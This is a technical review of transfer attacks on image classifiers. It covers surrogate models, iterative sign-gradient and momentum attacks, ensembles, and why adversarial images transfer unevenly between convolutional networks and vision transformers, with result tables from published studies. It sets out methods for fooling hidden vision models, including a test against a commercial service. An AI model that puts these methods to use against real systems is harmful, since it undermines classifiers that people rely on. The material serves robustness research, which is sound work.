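# Combining convolutional networks and vision transformers as surrogate models for transfer attacks

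## Surrogate models, transfer attacks and the two kinds of network

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, calculated change to its pixels that makes an image classifier mislabel it. People usually cannot see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that an image built to fool one network sometimes fools another, even one trained on entirely different examples. On handwritten digits, images built on a small network with layers of 200 units made a similar network with layers of 100 units err 20.3% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network.

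A transfer attack relies on adversarial images made for one model also fooling another. The attacker computes an adversarial image on one or more surrogates, which are models whose weights the attacker holds, and submits it to a target model whose weights and gradients are hidden. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the image on the target itself. Query attacks fall between the two. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide them into attacks that use the target's output scores and attacks that use only its final label. According to Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, the attacker in a pure transfer attack sends the target no queries while building the image. Some early black-box attacks don't meet this condition because the attacker first queried the target extensively to train an imitation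 of it.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the most an attacker may change any pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below on the grounds that people see such a change as slight noise, if at all. Sixteen has since become the standard setting for transfer experiments. It is fairly generous, since it lets every pixel change by up to about 6% of the full range.

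The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images built on one model that another model misclassifies, counting only images that the second model classified correctly before they were altered. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) met this condition by testing only on 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. Wang and colleagues instead divide by the total number of adversarial images, and Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy after the attack. By either measure, an attack that does nothing will seem to succeed 20% of the time against a target that mislabels a fifth of clean images.

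This can mislead badly when the target is a model trained to resist attacks, since such models tend to be less accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues ran more than two dozen gradient-based attacks from one surrogate. Their success rates ranged from 39.7% to 49.7% against one such model, and from 7.5% to 68.4% against a plain vision transformer. Most of that 39.7% probably comes from images the target misclassifies even without an attack.

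### The iterative sign-gradient attack

Most of the attacks compared in this literature are elaborations of one short procedure, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method" and which others call I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

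Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label and $x_t$ the picture after $t$ steps. $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$, so raising $J$ lowers that probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value of each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. (Training instead holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.) The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Clip moves any value more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value.

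I-FGSM discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its sign because the budget limits each pixel separately. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the best attack would move every pixel by its whole allowance in the direction that increases the loss. The older one-step method, FGSM, does this by setting $\alpha = \epsilon$. Real losses are not linear, so I-FGSM takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With the common settings of $\epsilon = 16$ and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel whose gradient never changes sign ends up at the edge of its budget, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves.

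Taking more steps makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate but often weaker on other models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, images built on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fooled that network 49.2% of the time with one step and 99.6% with ten. Their success rate against a vision transformer fell from 11.9% to 7.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to overfitting, in which the greedy steps climb to a local peak of the loss that is specific to the surrogate.

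Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, replacing the current gradient in the formula with a running total

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1}$$

in which the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep and the division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The best value of $\mu$ in their tests was about 1, at which $g$ is simply the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. Success from the convolutional network Inception-v3 against another, ResNet-152, rose from 16.2% to 35.6%, with no loss on the surrogate. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the same group's entry, which combined momentum with several surrogates, took first place in both attack tracks of the contest. MI-FGSM is now the default base on which many newer attacks build, so a comparison between two of them is often a comparison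 between two additions to it.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack leaves the procedure alone and changes only the loss. In place of one model's $J$ it uses the average over $K$ surrogates,

$$J_{\mathrm{ens}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

usually with equal weights of $1/K$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker computes one gradient per surrogate, averages them, and takes the sign once at the end. Where the surrogates agree about a pixel, it moves the way they agree. Where two of them disagree, the one with the larger gradient decides, and this is the root of the trouble that later attacks on mixed sets of models try to cure.

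Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed the first attack of this kind in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They hypothesized that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. Starting from 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, they built adversarial images on four networks and tested them on the fifth. Transfer rates rose from between 61% and 95% with single surrogates to between 94% and 100% with ensembles, which also needed smaller changes to the images.

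Those remarkable figures are not comparable with later ones, because the typical change per pixel was about 17 levels, more than a budget of 16 allows even if every pixel changes by the full 16, and because all five networks were convolutional, three of them versions of the same design. The group also tested images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. The researchers judged the service's labels unrelated to the picture for 76% of the images built on four networks and 57% of those built on one.

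Liu and colleagues averaged the models' predicted probabilities. An attacker can also average the losses, as in the formula above, or the logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared all three on four convolutional networks, holding out each in turn as the target. Under MI-FGSM, averaging logits beat averaging losses by 4 to 9 percentage points. Adding momentum had a larger effect. With averaged losses and Inception-v3 held out, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 81.9%.

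The reason averaging works is not obvious. Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five networks and found them close to perpendicular for most pictures, so the gradients give nearly unrelated directions for changing a picture. But when they plotted the region around one picture where each network still gave the right label, the boundaries lined up well. The networks seem to have roughly the same boundaries around the correct region, even though their local gradients differ.

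### How the two kinds of network process a picture

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. A filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 pixels by 3, and its output at each position depends only on the pixels beneath it. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the picture. Each later layer applies filters to the outputs of the layer before it, so the area of the picture that affects a single output, called the receptive field, grows with depth. With 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels after one layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three, and periodically shrinking the grid of outputs makes it grow faster. Early layers therefore combine only neighbouring pixels, and only later layers combine information from distant parts of the picture.

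A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the picture into squares. In the common version a picture of 224×224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16×16, and the network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for its position. Self-attention then relates the patches to one another. From every patch the network computes a query, a key and a value, and it updates each patch with a weighted average of all the values:

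$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the patches, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one patch's query and every patch's key into weights that add up to one. These weights set how strongly the patches are connected and vary with the picture, whereas the weights in a CNN's filter stay the same for every picture. Attention also lets patches in opposite corners of the picture influence each other in the first layer.

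For an attacker, the two kinds of network differ in how pixels affect the loss. A pixel enters a CNN through many overlapping filter positions, but it enters a plain ViT only through the patch that contains it. Their gradients are therefore likely to differ, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they differ widely and that the two kinds of network rely on different areas of a picture.

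Several well-known designs fall between CNNs and transformers. Swin is a transformer with some of a CNN's locality. It computes self-attention only within small windows of patches and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. It also progressively merges patches, which gives it something like the growing receptive field of a CNN. Visformer and ConvNeXt are hybrids in the sense that they have design features from both families. Visformer uses convolutions in its early stage and self-attention later. ConvNeXt is a ResNet modified with a series of design choices from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the picture into non-overlapping squares and much wider filters of 7×7. It has no self-attention.

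Papers differ in which networks they call vision transformers. Wang and colleagues count both Swin and Visformer as vision transformers, so an average over "transformers" hides large differences. When they built adversarial images on four CNNs together, the success rate was 32.2% against the plain ViT but 65.3% against Swin and 67.5% against Visformer.

### Adversarial training

Surrogates can also differ in how they learned. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

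$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pictures and labels, $\delta$ is the alteration, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which Mądry and colleagues approximate with projected gradient descent (PGD), essentially the I-FGSM loop started from a random point near the picture. The outer minimum is the training problem. In practice, each update attacks a batch of pictures using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. Because of the attack steps, this takes several times more computation than ordinary training.

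Adversarial training produces a robust model, but the robustness is only partial. The best network Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones. The perturbation budget ε used in training is separate from the ε of a later attack. A slightly robust model is one trained with a very small ε, and an attacker may well use it as a surrogate to craft images with an ε of 16.

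### Choosing surrogates for an unknown target

Dong and colleagues compare building an adversarial image to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and the hidden target as the test. More training data usually helps, and varied data helps more than near-copies. Their winning competition entry fits this analogy, since it averaged eight networks, four of them trained on adversarial images. All eight were CNNs because today's kind of vision transformer did not yet exist.

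Adding surrogates of the same kind does help against an unfamiliar target. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fooled the plain ViT 14.5% of the time, and using all four CNNs raised this to the 32.2% given above. Two thirds of the images still failed against the ViT, even though nearly all of them fooled the four surrogates. Each added surrogate also requires another gradient computation at every step and more memory, which limits how many the attacker can use.

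An attacker who doesn't know the target must decide how a few surrogates should differ. They can differ in architecture, robust training, and training data and objective. The effects of these differences are hard to separate because published models seldom differ in only one respect. A ViT has often been trained on different images, for longer and with a different recipe than a ResNet in the same public collection, so an experiment that swaps one for the other changes all of these at once.

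## How attacks transfer between CNNs and vision transformers

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reports one of the first large tests of transfer between CNNs and vision transformers (ViTs). The test used seven networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard dataset for this research. Three were ViTs, two were ordinary ResNets, and two were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNet-type CNNs that, like the ViTs, were first trained on a larger set of photographs.

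For each pair of networks, the experiment used 1,000 pictures that both classified correctly. Adversarial images were built on one network with three attacks (FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM) and tested on the other, and the highest of the three transfer rates was kept. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 16 out of 255.

The table gives Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet results in percent, with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns. The paper's text and caption contradict each other about which is which, but the rates quoted in its discussion fit only this reading. In the model names, B means 12 layers, L means 24, 16 is the patch width in pixels, and "(512)" marks a ViT that takes 512×512-pixel images.

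| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| BiT-50x1 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B-16 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 |
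| ViT-L-16 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 |
| ViT-L-16 (512) | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 43.4 | – |

Images built on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, while images built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 only 23.8% of the time. The relative gap was wider between ViT-L-16 (512) and BiT-50x1, at 34.3% with the ViT as surrogate and 11.8% with the CNN. The ViT was the better surrogate in eleven of the twelve ViT-CNN pairs. The exception was ViT-L-16 (512) with ResNet-152, where the success rate was 23.2% with the ViT as surrogate and 26.6% with the ResNet, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images.

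When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD directly on each of the seven networks, every network misclassified every picture, so none of this comes from a failure to attack the surrogate. Keeping the best of three attacks does raise all the rates a little, and it means the rates for the two directions of a pair may come from different attacks.

### How good a surrogate is a ViT?

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, reported less promising results with ViTs as surrogates. They ran MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 on DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, and the resulting images had only moderate success on other networks. Larger surrogates did worse. DeiT-B has about 17 times as many parameters as DeiT-T and classifies better, but its images fooled both ResNet-152 and the large transformer ViT-L less often.

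This odd result led Naseer and colleagues to ask whether large ViTs have weak features or the usual attack uses them badly. A conventional attack takes its gradient only from the final output, although a ViT's intermediate layers also hold information about the class. They designed an attack that uses those layers, and it transferred much better, which suggests that the conventional attack was the problem.

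The two studies conflict less than their tone suggests. A 44% rate is well above 24%, but it still means that most of the images failed. The studies also used different ViTs, pre-training and attacks, and at least two of these differences can change the result a lot.

The choice of ViT matters. In the table above, replacing ViT-B-16 with ViT-L-16 (512) as the surrogate lowers the rate against ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 28.4%. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found a similar spread in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, which tested images from seven surrogates on 18 networks. With PGD, images built on ViT-B/16 fooled an average of 5.1 of the 18 networks, counting the surrogate itself, and those built on DeiT-B fooled 5.3. Images built on Swin-B, also a transformer, fooled only 2.7. The CNN surrogates varied just as much, from 2.4 for Inception-v3 to 5.5 for VGG-16, an older and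 simpler design.

The choice of attack matters at least as much. With the same two networks and the same budget of 16, Yu and colleagues got transfer rates from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 of 10.2% with PGD, 21.6% with MI-FGSM and 36.7% with DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. ViTs could therefore seem like poor or decent surrogates for CNNs, depending on the attack used.

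The effect of pre-training is harder to judge. Mahmood and colleagues' ViTs were pre-trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet, whereas DeiT was not. The near-tie between ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B suggests that this matters little for average transfer, since the two have similar architectures and usually differ in pre-training. But their training recipes also differ in other ways, which could offset an effect of pre-training.

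### The same pair in later studies

Most of these studies include ResNet-50 and a plain ViT, so this pair gives some idea of how far results from different laboratories agree. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, tested transfer from ResNet-50 to the ViT with half the usual budget, and Wang and colleagues tested it with the full 16. The rates below are percentages. The first three studies used the 12-layer ViT with 16-pixel patches, but Wang and colleagues don't give the size of theirs.

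| Study | Budget | Attack | ResNet-50 to ViT | ViT to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | about 16 | best of three | 23.8 | 44.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 | PGD | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 | MI-FGSM | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 | DI | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Wu and Luo | 8 | MI-FGSM | 6.8 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | MI-FGSM | 14.5 | not tested |

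Wherever researchers measured both directions, the ViT was the better surrogate. Yu and colleagues tested six attacks in both directions, and each had a success rate roughly three to five times as high from the ViT as from the ResNet. Attacks from ResNet-50 to ViT had success rates between 2.3% and 23.8%. Using the same attack, Wu and Luo got a slightly higher rate with a perturbation budget of 8 than Yu and colleagues got with 16.

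Part of the spread comes from how each group chose and counted its images. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 images that all seven surrogates classified correctly. These are probably easier images, which are harder to make a network misclassify. They also counted only the adversarial images that had fooled the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues required only that both networks in a pair classify the original image correctly, while Wang and colleagues did not exclude images that the target misclassified even without an attack.

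Two papers that both report on "ResNet-50" may also have attacked rather different models. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, now offers ResNet weights from a newer training recipe that makes them harder to fool. It seems safest to compare rates within a study and to trust only the direction of a difference between studies.

Wu and Luo report the sharpest drop between families. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN, 58.62% of the time, but fooled ViT-Base only 6.82% of the time and MLP-Mixer 11.58%. MLP-Mixer splits the image into patches as a ViT does but relates them through fully connected layers instead of self-attention.

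The drop is usually smaller than the DenseNet-121 result suggests, because DenseNet-121 was the easiest to fool of the seven CNNs that Wu and Luo tested. Only 31.56% of the images fooled ResNet-152, which is in the same family as the surrogate, and 29.32% fooled PNASNet, the hardest CNN to fool. The difference is still large, with an average rate of about 44% across the seven CNNs and about 7% across four transformers, and every transformer's rate was well below PNASNet's.

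The gap was narrower in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. MI-FGSM attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled the three other CNNs between 37.4% and 57.9% of the time. They fooled the plain ViT 14.5% of the time, PiT (a ViT that shrinks its grid of patches with depth, much as a CNN does) 22.5%, the hybrid model Visformer 26.2%, and Swin 28.1%.

Newer attacks on the same single surrogate nearly remove the gap. MEF, which searches for images around which the loss stays high in every direction, raised the rates to between 91.4% and 95.3% on the CNNs and between 68.4% and 88.7% on the other four. OPS, which averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, reached 90.6% on the plain ViT and more than 98% on each CNN. Differences are hard to see at rates this high, and attacks that average over many copies require more computation. Still, ResNet-50 evidently contains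 enough information to fool a ViT most of the time, which MI-FGSM fails to extract.

Wang and colleagues tested only attacks made for transformers when the ViT was the surrogate, so their tables don't allow a fair comparison of the two directions of transfer. Surprisingly, images built on the ViT fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled Swin in eight of the ten attacks, and more often than they fooled PiT and Visformer in all ten. PNA with PatchOut, for example, reached 69.3% on VGG-16, 64.2% on Swin and 55.8% on PiT, but only 47.3% on ResNet-50. Some of VGG-16's errors may be ones it also makes on clean images, but an attacker with a ViT may still find an old CNN easier to fool than a newer transformer.

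### Transfer within each family

Whether two networks belong to the same family doesn't fully determine how easily attacks transfer between them. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on four sets of medical images, using four CNNs and three transformers, and tested each image only on networks of the surrogate's own family. The average success rate was between 91.1% and 93.4% for every pair of different transformers. Among the CNNs, it ranged from about 72% to 82%, with ResNet-50 the hardest target and Inception-v3 the easiest.

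These figures are hard to trust. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on medical pictures, so the networks had never learned the labels they were tested on. The success rate would therefore include many errors that the attack did not cause. If the attack had caused most of the errors, a much larger budget should have caused many more, but raising the budget sixteenfold, from 2 to 32, increased the rate between CNNs only from 75.5% to 79.0%, and the rate between transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%.

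Transfer between transformers varied much more in studies that excluded images the models already misclassified without an attack. Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks transferred between ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16 about 90% of the time, but from ViT-L-16 (512) to ViT-B-16 only 28.0% of the time, no more often than to ResNet-50. Using PGD, Yu and colleagues measured transfer rates of 29.5% from ViT-B/16 to DeiT-B and 14.0% to Swin-B. They also found that Inception-v3 was the hardest of their CNNs to fool, the opposite of the medical result.

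### Distance, direction and difficulty

A low transfer rate can have several causes, and papers often treat them as one. The two networks may have little in common. The surrogate may produce images that transfer badly to everything. Or the target may be hard to fool whatever the attacker uses. A crude formula helps to keep these apart:

$$t_{ij} = s_i + v_j - d_{ij}, \qquad d_{ij} = d_{ji}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the transfer rate from surrogate $i$ to target $j$, $s_i$ is how well images built on $i$ transfer in general, $v_j$ is how easily $j$ falls for anyone's images, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two networks. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

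$$t_{ij} - t_{ji} = (s_i - v_i) - (s_j - v_j)$$

and the distance drops out. So the fact that CNNs and ViTs are built differently can explain why transfer between them is low, but it cannot by itself explain why transfer is lower in one direction. That takes something lopsided, such as a better surrogate or an easier target. It could also be that one network responds to everything the other responds to and more besides, in which case the distance is not really the same both ways.

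Real transfer rates don't follow this formula closely. In the data from Mahmood and colleagues, ViT-B-16 leads BiT-50x1 by 31.0 points and ResNet-50 by 20.2. The formula therefore predicts that ResNet-50 leads BiT-50x1 by 10.8 points, but the actual lead is 30.6. The formula does get the order of the three networks right.

In the same data, attacks transfer better within the ResNet and ViT groups than between them. ResNet-50 fools ResNet-152 86.7% of the time and ViT-B-16 fools ViT-L-16 89.1% of the time, while the rates between the two groups are at most half as high. But some attacks transfer better from a transformer to a CNN than between two CNNs. BiT-50x1 and ResNet-50 are both 50-layer CNNs, yet BiT-50x1 fools ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, while ViT-B-16, a transformer, fools it 44.0% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treated ViTs, BiT models and ResNets as three separate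 groups.

The asymmetry also occurs between CNNs. ResNet-50's 30.6-point lead over BiT-50x1 is larger than any gap between a ViT and a ResNet in the table. The BiT models are poor surrogates for nearly every target, which accounts for much of the very low transfer from "CNNs" to ViTs in the 2021 results. With ResNets alone, transfer averages about 24% from ResNets to ViTs and 37% from ViTs to ResNets.

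Attacks from six surrogates of three kinds (ResNets, ViTs and one other BiT model) fooled BiT-152x4 only 24.4% to 27.4% of the time. The other BiT model did no better than the ResNets and ViTs. Because all six transferred poorly to BiT-152x4, using it as the only CNN target would wrongly suggest that ViTs transfer poorly to CNNs in general. The rates are so similar that they may reflect how the network responds to any perturbation of that size, and testing it with random noise would show whether they do.

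Attacks can also transfer between models that process images very differently. Yu and colleagues tested attacks on spiking networks, whose units pass on discrete pulses instead of continuous values. Images made with PGD on ViT-B/16 fooled a spiking network converted from a ResNet 57.3% of the time, about as often as they fooled the smaller transformer ViT-S/16 (57.6%). Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the spiking network about as often, at 53.8%. Yu and colleagues did not check that the spiking networks classified the clean images correctly, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack.

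### Proposed causes of the asymmetry

Differences in accuracy don't seem to fully explain why attacks transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than in the other direction in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues. More accurate networks may be harder to fool and make better surrogates, and ViT-B-16 classified 80.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.5% for ResNet-50. But the ViT was also the better surrogate in pairs with almost equal accuracy. BiT-50x1 scored 79.9%, close to ViT-B-16, yet the transfer rate was 40.8% from the ViT to BiT-50x1 and 9.8% in the other direction. ViT-L-16 (512) and BiT-152x4 scored 85.4% and 85.3%, and the ViT was about twice as good a surrogate.

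Clean accuracy does not explain the asymmetry, because among the CNNs, the more accurate BiT-50x1 misclassifies ResNet-50's adversarial images more than twice as often as ResNet-50 misclassifies BiT-50x1's. Yu and colleagues found, as Naseer and colleagues had with DeiT, that attacks transfer less well from larger models. Size alone would therefore make a large ViT a worse surrogate than a small CNN, but large ViTs usually aren't worse.

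*Gradient quality.* There is better evidence that the gradient of an ordinary network is a poor guide to what will fool other networks. Some attacks transfer better when they change only how they compute the gradient, leaving the network's weights and outputs alone. SGM, for example, takes a larger share of the gradient from a ResNet's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 was 2.3% with PGD and 13.4% with SGM. PNA similarly ignores the part of a ViT's gradient that passes through the attention weights. The rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 was 10.2% with PGD alone and 16.7% with PNA added.

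With a correction on each side, the rates are nearly even, at 13.4% and 16.7%. This could mean that most of the asymmetry between these two networks comes from how badly the standard attack uses the ResNet, which would fit with the success of newer attacks on ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues did not design the comparison to test this, and the two corrections may not be equally strong. When they instead gave both networks the same improvement, DI, the gap in percentage points grew.

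It's also unclear what makes a gradient good for transfer, since a gradient can work very well on its own network and still transfer badly. In the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, after one step of FGSM, ResNet-50 still classified 11.8% of pictures correctly, ViT-B-16 23.1% and BiT-50x1 28.7%. ResNet-50's gradient was therefore the most effective of the three against its own network, yet ViT-B-16 is the better surrogate. Better gradients demonstrably raise transfer, but the claim that ViTs transfer further because their gradients are better remains a conjecture.

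An attack on a ViT might leave marks along its patch grid that only affect networks with the same grid. Yu and colleagues tested transformers with different patch sizes and found that transfer was very high when the sizes matched, and that patch size mattered more than model size. This may partly explain why ViT-L-16 (512) does so poorly against the other ViTs, since each of its 16-pixel patches covers only as much of the scene as a 7-pixel patch would in a 224×224 image.

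But when Yu and colleagues tested the same images on CNNs, they found no pattern by patch size. The patch grid therefore seems to affect transfer among transformers, but not to explain how well images made with a ViT work on CNNs.

In the other direction, Wu and Luo found that adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fail against MLP-Mixer almost as badly as against a ViT, so a network doesn't need self-attention to resist them. The reason might be that both models split the image into patches, or that both combine distant parts of it from the first layers on. Wu and Luo favour the second explanation. They hypothesise that a CNN's adversarial images transfer badly because a CNN uses too little of the wider context.

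Their supporting evidence is an attack that shuffles values inside the surrogate CNN to imitate long-range connections, which did raise transfer to ViTs. But swapping only neighbouring values worked better than scattering them across the whole picture (25.4% against 16.4% on ViT-Base). One would expect the reverse if the lack of long-range connections were what limited transfer. The two versions also differed in where and how often they shuffled, so the result does not clearly refute the hypothesis, but the hypothesis still needs a more direct test.

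CNNs and ViTs may rely on different image frequencies. An image combines coarse patterns that vary slowly (low frequencies) with fine ones that vary from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). If CNNs relied mainly on fine texture and ViTs on coarse shape, an attack on a CNN would mostly change detail that a ViT ignores. None of these studies tested this directly. TI, a standard attack, comes close, though it wasn't designed as a test, because it blurs the gradient before each step and so removes much of the fine detail from the perturbation.

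On ResNet-50, blurring did roughly what the frequency account predicts. Yu and colleagues found that, compared with PGD, it lowered the rate against DenseNet-121 from 49.0% to 41.2% and raised the rate against ViT-B/16 from 2.3% to 3.6%. But it lowered the rate against Swin-B. Wang and colleagues, who added the blur to MI-FGSM, also found that the rate against Swin fell, from 28.1% to 19.0%, while the rate against the plain ViT barely moved, from 14.5% to 15.3%.

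The results from ViT-B/16 fit the frequency explanation less well. If ViTs depended on coarse patterns, blurring should do little harm to attacks between ViTs, but it lowered the rate against ViT-S/16 from 57.6% to 39.8%. The rate against ResNet-50 stayed at about 10%. The frequency explanation is a conjecture, and its simple form is probably wrong. A simpler reading of both sets of numbers is that related networks share fine detail most closely, whichever family they belong to.

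*Different image regions.* Zou and colleagues report that CNNs and ViTs rely on different areas of a picture. If so, an attack on one kind of model may disturb areas that the other hardly uses. This plausibly explains why transfer is low in general, but it explains the asymmetry less well, because a lack of overlap would hinder transfer in both directions. To explain the asymmetry, a ViT would have to use most of the area that a CNN uses, plus other areas.

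BSR, an attack by Wang and colleagues, cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them so that different models attend to more similar areas. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the transfer rate against the plain ViT from 14.5% to 54.3%. But it also raised the rate against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 96.8%, and other transformations not specifically related to attention did as well or better against the ViT. Averaging gradients over many altered copies of an image seems to help regardless of how the copies differ. A proper test would confine the perturbation to the areas that one network relies on and compare transfer rates in both directions.

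## The case that architecture is the most useful difference between surrogates

If attacks transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs, an attacker who doesn't know the target would seem to need one of each. But two networks of the same design can also differ, in their random starting weights, their training settings or their data, and retraining one network several ways might provide just as much variety. To argue for architecture, one has to measure all of these differences on the same scale. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, did this with 69 ImageNet classifiers. Theirs is probably the best evidence for the architecture view, at least among ordinarily trained models. (They left out robust models, apart from a small appendix test on CIFAR-10.)

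### A similarity score based on transfer

The 69 classifiers come from PyTorch Image Models, a public library, and each classifies between 79% and 83% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Hwang and colleagues excluded models trained on extra data, models that take unusually small or large pictures, and models trained by distillation, in which one network is trained to copy another's outputs. They attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8, using 5,000 pictures, and tested the results on the other models, which gave 2,346 pairs of models.

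Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is the logarithm of the average of the two transfer rates in a pair:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

$X_{AB}$ is the set of images that models $A$ and $B$ both classify correctly, $x_A$ is the adversarial image built on model $A$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The constant $\varepsilon_s$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined when no image transfers, and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. If 40% of images transfer from $A$ to $B$ and 20% from $B$ to $A$, the average is 30% and the score is $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. Two identical models score $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ if the attack always works on the model it was built for.

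The score is fairly stable. For one pair, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the average transfer rate had a standard deviation of only 0.77 percentage points across samples of 5,000 pictures. The choice of attack also made little difference. On eight of the models, scores from PGD and from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, had a correlation of 0.98. MI-FGSM and a version of PGD restricted to low frequencies gave similar results, and the low-frequency result is some further evidence against the simple frequency explanation of the gap between CNNs and ViTs. But a high correlation only means that the pairs stay in roughly the same order, and a better attack can still raise all the rates, as newer attacks on ResNet-50 do.

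### Retraining a network or changing its design

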